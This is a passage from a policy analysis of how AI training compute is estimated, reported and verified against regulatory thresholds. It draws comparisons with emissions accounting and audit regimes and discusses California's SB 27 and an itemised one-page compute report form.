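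To prevent the conduct in the first three rows, lawmakers would have to change the rule, for example by requiring developers to choose an estimation method before training and keep to it. Punishing false reports would not prevent that conduct. Auditors could uncover false figures, but they might only confirm that a misleading figure followed the rules.

### Signs of avoidance by AI developers

It is much harder to tell whether an AI developer has kept a model below a threshold on purpose. McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but they could have stayed below that level through either deliberate avoidance or efficient training. Anthropic's support for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP makes it less likely that the company was trying to escape regulation.

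Meta's Maverick is smaller than its teacher, Behemoth, but this is just as ambiguous, because small models are also cheaper to run. To show avoidance, researchers would need either evidence about the decision itself, such as an internal plan to shrink a training run because of the law, or an unusual number of models just below a threshold.

The second kind of evidence, a cluster of models just below 10^26 FLOP, would be difficult to see from outside. Erben and colleagues found that two standard methods of estimating compute differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If an estimate were wrong by that much, a model that took 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP could appear to have taken anywhere from 6.8 × 10^25 to 1.33 × 10^26, and the cluster would look like a scatter on both sides of 10^26.

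Few models are near a threshold in any one year, which makes the problem worse. Suppose researchers knew the exact compute of 12 such models and found eight below the threshold. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, at least eight would fall below it by chance about one time in five. Researchers would need several years of data, and training methods and the thresholds might change in that time.

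The HFC-23 plants were easier to study because they had to file monitoring reports to receive credits, so the firms that gained most from gaming also produced the evidence of it. But a developer that stays below an AI threshold may not have to report anything. A lack of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that developers are not avoiding the thresholds.

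## Estimates, itemised reports and outside verification

To compare developers, regulators need compute figures that every developer calculates the same way and outsiders can check. Developers usually estimate their training compute rather than counting each operation. Erben and colleagues warn that no method gives the exact number, partly because the software that turns a model's arithmetic into chip instructions affects how many operations the chips perform.

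### Two estimates of one run

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Meta reported about 30.8 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. On its cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, that is about 78 days, or 6.78 × 10^6 seconds. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second, and Meta achieved about 40% of that. The estimate is 16,384 × (6.78 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40, or 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

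The architecture-based method is the 6ND formula, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the same model. It leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed calculation that includes this work and gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the formula's estimate is only about 6% too low.

Utilisation is the hardest input for an outsider to guess. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for most language models. Someone who knew Meta's chip-hours but not its utilisation could only have estimated the run at between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers also measure utilisation in different ways. If they count all the arithmetic the chips did, the compute total includes recomputed activations, which the European Commission leaves out.

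Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method for regulation. It is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. But it measures only how much arithmetic the chips did, so the usage records can't separate two programs that share a chip. A developer could avoid this problem by running counted and uncounted work on different chips, though this might slow down training.

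A count with many exclusions, like the Commission's, depends on the architecture-based method because that method can assign operations to each stage of training. For this reason, Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular techniques, although their own test excludes the generation of reusable synthetic data.

### How much a 30% error matters

Erben and colleagues report that the two methods give similar results when developers disclose all the necessary details, and differ by at most a factor of two even when outsiders have to guess some inputs. They recommend using one method to check the other. A regulator could also combine the two estimates by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product). For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, very close to the detailed calculation.

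A geometric mean suits these estimates because each is a product, so errors in its inputs multiply. It treats an estimate that is twice the true figure and one that is half of it as equally wrong. The type of average can determine whether a model exceeds California's threshold. If the two estimates are 8.4 × 10^25 and 1.18 × 10^26, their ordinary average is 1.01 × 10^26, just above the threshold, but their geometric mean is 9.96 × 10^25, just below it. Averaging also limits the effect of one false figure, since a developer that halved one of its two estimates would lower the geometric mean by 29%.

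The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30%. A model reported at 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP might have taken anything from 6 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25. Any model reported at between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP could actually be above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Away from the threshold, the boundary matters much more than the margin. The table applies a 30% error to the hypothetical student model with 40 billion parameters, whose developer also trained a large teacher:

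| Boundary | Estimate (FLOP) | 30% lower | 30% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 3.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| European Commission | 6.4 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^24 | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| Whole project | 1.08 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

Even with an error of this size, both final-model counts would stay below 10^25 and the whole-project count would stay above it. But switching from the Commission's boundary to the whole project multiplies the total by 17.

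### How emissions regimes treat weak data

The EU's emissions trading system sets accuracy tiers for each measurement. For the amount of fuel a site burns, the weakest tier allows an error of 7.5% and the strictest allows 1.5%. Sites that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year must normally meet the strictest tier for their main fuels, unless they can show that this is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. Precision is worth paying for here because each tonne has a price. At an allowance price of €75 a tonne, an error of 1.5% on 500,000 tonnes is worth about €560,000.

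A compute threshold doesn't charge developers for each operation, so its tiers should depend on how close a model is to the threshold rather than on the model's size. The two estimation methods should agree to within a factor of two, so a regulator could accept a single estimate from a developer whose figure is less than half the threshold or more than twice it. Developers in between would have to use both methods and have the result checked.

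Each site in the trading system must also have its yearly report checked by a nationally accredited verifier. The verifier treats errors as serious if they exceed 5% of the site's emissions, or 2% for the largest sites. If an operator doesn't submit a verified report, the authorities estimate the site's emissions themselves, using cautious assumptions so that the operator gains nothing by failing to submit one.

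The EU's carbon border levy uses default values for the same purpose. An importer that lacks verified data from its supplier must use a default, which is generally the average for that product in the exporting country plus a mark-up. For most goods the mark-up is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028.

The default is marked up because a plain average would benefit the dirtiest producers. If a country's steel wire averages 2 tonnes of emissions per tonne of wire, the default is 2.2 in 2026 and 2.6 in 2028. A mill that emits 1.6 has a reason to pay for verification in either year. A mill that emits 2.4 is better off with the default in 2026, but by 2028 the default exceeds its actual emissions, so it also gains by reporting them.

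A compute rule could use a high default for teacher models. If a developer trained a student model on another company's model and that company wouldn't disclose its compute, the regulator could assume the teacher was above the threshold. This would give customers a reason to prefer suppliers that provide a verified figure. It would also be hard on a small developer whose supplier refused, so the rule would need the same limits on size or share of training data as any inheritance rule.

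### Whether outside checks improve accuracy

Auditors can give company emissions reports one of two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, an auditor mainly questions staff and looks for odd patterns in the figures, then states that nothing suggested a serious error. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does more testing of the underlying records and gives an opinion that the figures are fair. EU sustainability reporting requires only limited assurance, and lawmakers have dropped the plan to move to reasonable assurance. California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, provides for limited assurance at first and reasonable assurance from 2030.

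Some of the best evidence on outside checks comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some plants instead had auditors assigned at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements.

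Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. But the old system already had outside auditors, so their presence alone did not make the reports accurate.

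Evidence from carbon markets is more encouraging but harder to interpret. Da Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared the emissions that firms in Beijing's trial carbon market reported with the figures their verifiers approved. The average gap fell from 17% for 2012 to 4% for 2014. Firms probably became better at reporting, and the early gap suggests that verifiers were correcting real errors. But the comparison can't show that the verified figures were right, because a lenient verifier would also leave a small gap.

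An auditor also checks a figure only against the rules on which compute to count, so auditors working under different rules could correctly approve very different totals for the same model.

### Separate lines instead of one total

Emissions accountants often avoid arguments over what belongs in a total by reporting items separately. The GHG Protocol keeps the three scopes separate, requires two figures for Scope 2, and puts carbon dioxide from burning wood and other plant material outside the scopes.

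As of 2026, the GHG Protocol is extending this idea in its work on multi-statement reporting. A company would report its physical emissions in one statement, the effect of certificates and similar contracts in a second, and the estimated impact of its climate projects in a third. It couldn't subtract the third from the first to make its own emissions look smaller. Readers who distrust certificates could ignore the second statement and still use the others.

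Casper and co-authors have also called for itemised compute reports. With a separate figure for each item, regulators could change which items count toward a threshold without asking developers for new data, and researchers could test which items help predict capability.

### California's SB 27

A California bill would require a simple form of itemised report. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, among its sponsors. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the reports.

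White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislature has not yet considered the bill and that the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

SB 27 would use the figures to control how companies divide their compute, not to classify models. After making formal findings and considering less burdensome options, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could set compute limits and require companies to devote a minimum share of compute to risk mitigation. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a cap on the share of compute a company devotes to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) describes proportional limits on AI research and development more generally, which would affect many more experiments.

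A limit on a share creates its own accounting problems. Take a developer that uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a month:

| Purpose | FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 3 × 10^26 | 60% |
| Serving customers | 1.75 × 10^26 | 35% |
| Risk mitigation | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5% |

If the state capped research at 50%, the developer could comply by doing less research. It could also reclassify 5 × 10^25 FLOP of preference training from "research" to "risk mitigation", on the grounds that this training makes the model better behaved. Or it could serve more customers, since another 10^26 FLOP of service would bring research down to 50% of the total with no cut to research. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, supports other parts of the bill but worries about fractional caps.

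The first of these workarounds depends on the legal definition of risk mitigation. Auditors can check how many chip-hours a job used, but many jobs have more than one purpose. A narrow definition covering only evaluations, red-teaming and research on controlling models would be easier to audit, but it would exclude some useful safety training.

SB 27's three categories also wouldn't show whether a particular model had crossed a compute threshold, because final training, teacher models, abandoned runs and experiments would presumably all fall under research and development. A companion bill, AB 1, deals with models directly. Mowshowitz explains that it would lower California's threshold to 10^25 FLOP and place evaluators at developers.

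### A one-page report form

A form for compute thresholds needs lines that match the disputed items. The top of the page would give the model's name, any earlier models whose parameters it inherits, the estimation methods, the numerical precision and the name of the verifier. The developer would then fill in six lines, with an error range for each. The example uses the hypothetical student again:

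| Line | What the developer enters | Example (FLOP) | Possible use in a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Final training | All training behind the released parameters, including inherited runs and attempts made during reinforcement learning | 3.4 × 10^24 | Counts toward the model's total |
| 2. Generated data | Private training data and teacher labels, including rejected samples | 3 × 10^24 | Counts toward the model's total |
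| 3. Teacher training | Each teacher's training compute and its owner, or a default | 6 × 10^25 | Compared with the threshold separately |
| 4. Abandoned runs | Large runs that left nothing in the model | 1.2 × 10^24 | Company-wide test only |
| 5. Experiments | All smaller runs by the company in the period | 4 × 10^25 | Company-wide test only |
| 6. Inference | Compute per task at fixed budgets, with success rates | 8 × 10^13 to 8 × 10^16 per task | None; may prompt closer testing |

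Lines 1 and 2 add up to 6.4 × 10^24, the same total as under the Commission's guidelines. They are the best candidates to include in a model's count because the compute in both lines shapes the released model and the developer can trace it to that model.

Line 3 should stay out of that sum, because adding the teacher's compute to its students' totals, or dividing it among them, can make those totals misleading. A law could instead apply some duties when the teacher is above a threshold and the student meets a minimum size, much as New York's original bill did. In this example, the teacher exceeds 10^25, so the student might need closer examination in the EU even though its own total is below that threshold.

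Lines 4 and 5 are more useful for a rule about companies, because such a rule doesn't have to divide experiments among models. Line 6 uses different units from the other lines, so it can't be added to them. Its range runs from 1,000 tokens per task to 1 million for a model with 40 billion parameters.

### What a verifier could check

A verifier could start by comparing the form with the developer's total computing capacity. Suppose the developer ran 10,000 H100s for a year solely for this project. At 35% utilisation, they would have performed 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 1.08 × 10^26 on lines 1 to 5. If the developer left out its experiments, more than a third of the chips' work would be unexplained. But the developer could close that gap by claiming that utilisation was only 22%, so the verifier would need utilisation records as well as a list of chips.

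Checking the company's total also wouldn't reveal work recorded on the wrong line. A developer with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP on lines 1 and 2 could record 10^24 FLOP of its data generation as an experiment. Its model would then fall below the EU's threshold, while the company's total stayed the same. To catch this, a verifier would have to pick some jobs at random and trace what happened to their outputs.

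Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat a more than tenfold difference between a developer's two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That would catch only very large errors, so a developer whose model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9 × 10^24 from one method, below the EU's threshold, and still pass. The comparison also relies on information from the developer, so it would not detect false figures that were consistent with each other. Electricity records could provide another estimate if they were detailed enough to separate a training run from other work.

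Cloud companies have more independent evidence. They know from billing and performance records how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and whether fast connections linked them together. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 100 days, the chips could perform 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed, or between 1.7 × 10^25 and 5.1 × 10^25 at 20% to 60% utilisation. The customer may have used the chips for several jobs, so this total is an upper limit on the size of any one run.

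These records have other gaps. A developer can split its work among several cloud companies. If it owns its data centres or belongs to the same group as its cloud provider, the records are not independent. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or would have to enforce its law abroad. They suggest a voluntary system in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to support their reports. This would be useful to honest developers, but it would not expose hidden runs because a developer could choose not to request the records.

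Cloud companies could also identify customers who rent more than a set amount of compute. Unlike a form filled in by the developer, this would help regulators look for runs that nobody reported.

### Confidentiality and cost

A detailed public form could give away trade secrets. If competitors estimated from the student's speed and price that it had 40 billion parameters, they could divide line 1 by 6 × (4 × 10^10) and infer that it trained on at most about 14 trillion tokens. The lines for experiments and generated data would reveal how the company approaches research. Monthly reports like those in SB 27 might also show competitors when a large training run had begun.

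Developers could give the exact figures only to the regulator and verifier, and publish each line as a range, such as 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. Delaying publication by a few months would make the timing less useful to competitors. The public would lose some ability to check the figures, but could still see whether most of a project's compute went into the released model or into a teacher model.

The record-keeping should be manageable for large developers, which already track their compute closely because it is expensive. Erben and colleagues warn against requiring logs from every chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips something fails about every 30 minutes. They suggest accepting averages for the number of working chips, utilisation and total running time. Smaller developers far below a threshold could file a single estimate without paying for verification.

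Outside verification would be a new expense. According to Focal News, Becker has said that SB 27 would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest and that the cost of independent evaluation is still undecided. The Gujarat experiment is a reason to have those laboratories pay into a common fund and let the state assign the evaluators. That might be difficult with only five laboratories, because many people who understand large training runs well enough to audit them have worked for one of the five or may want to.
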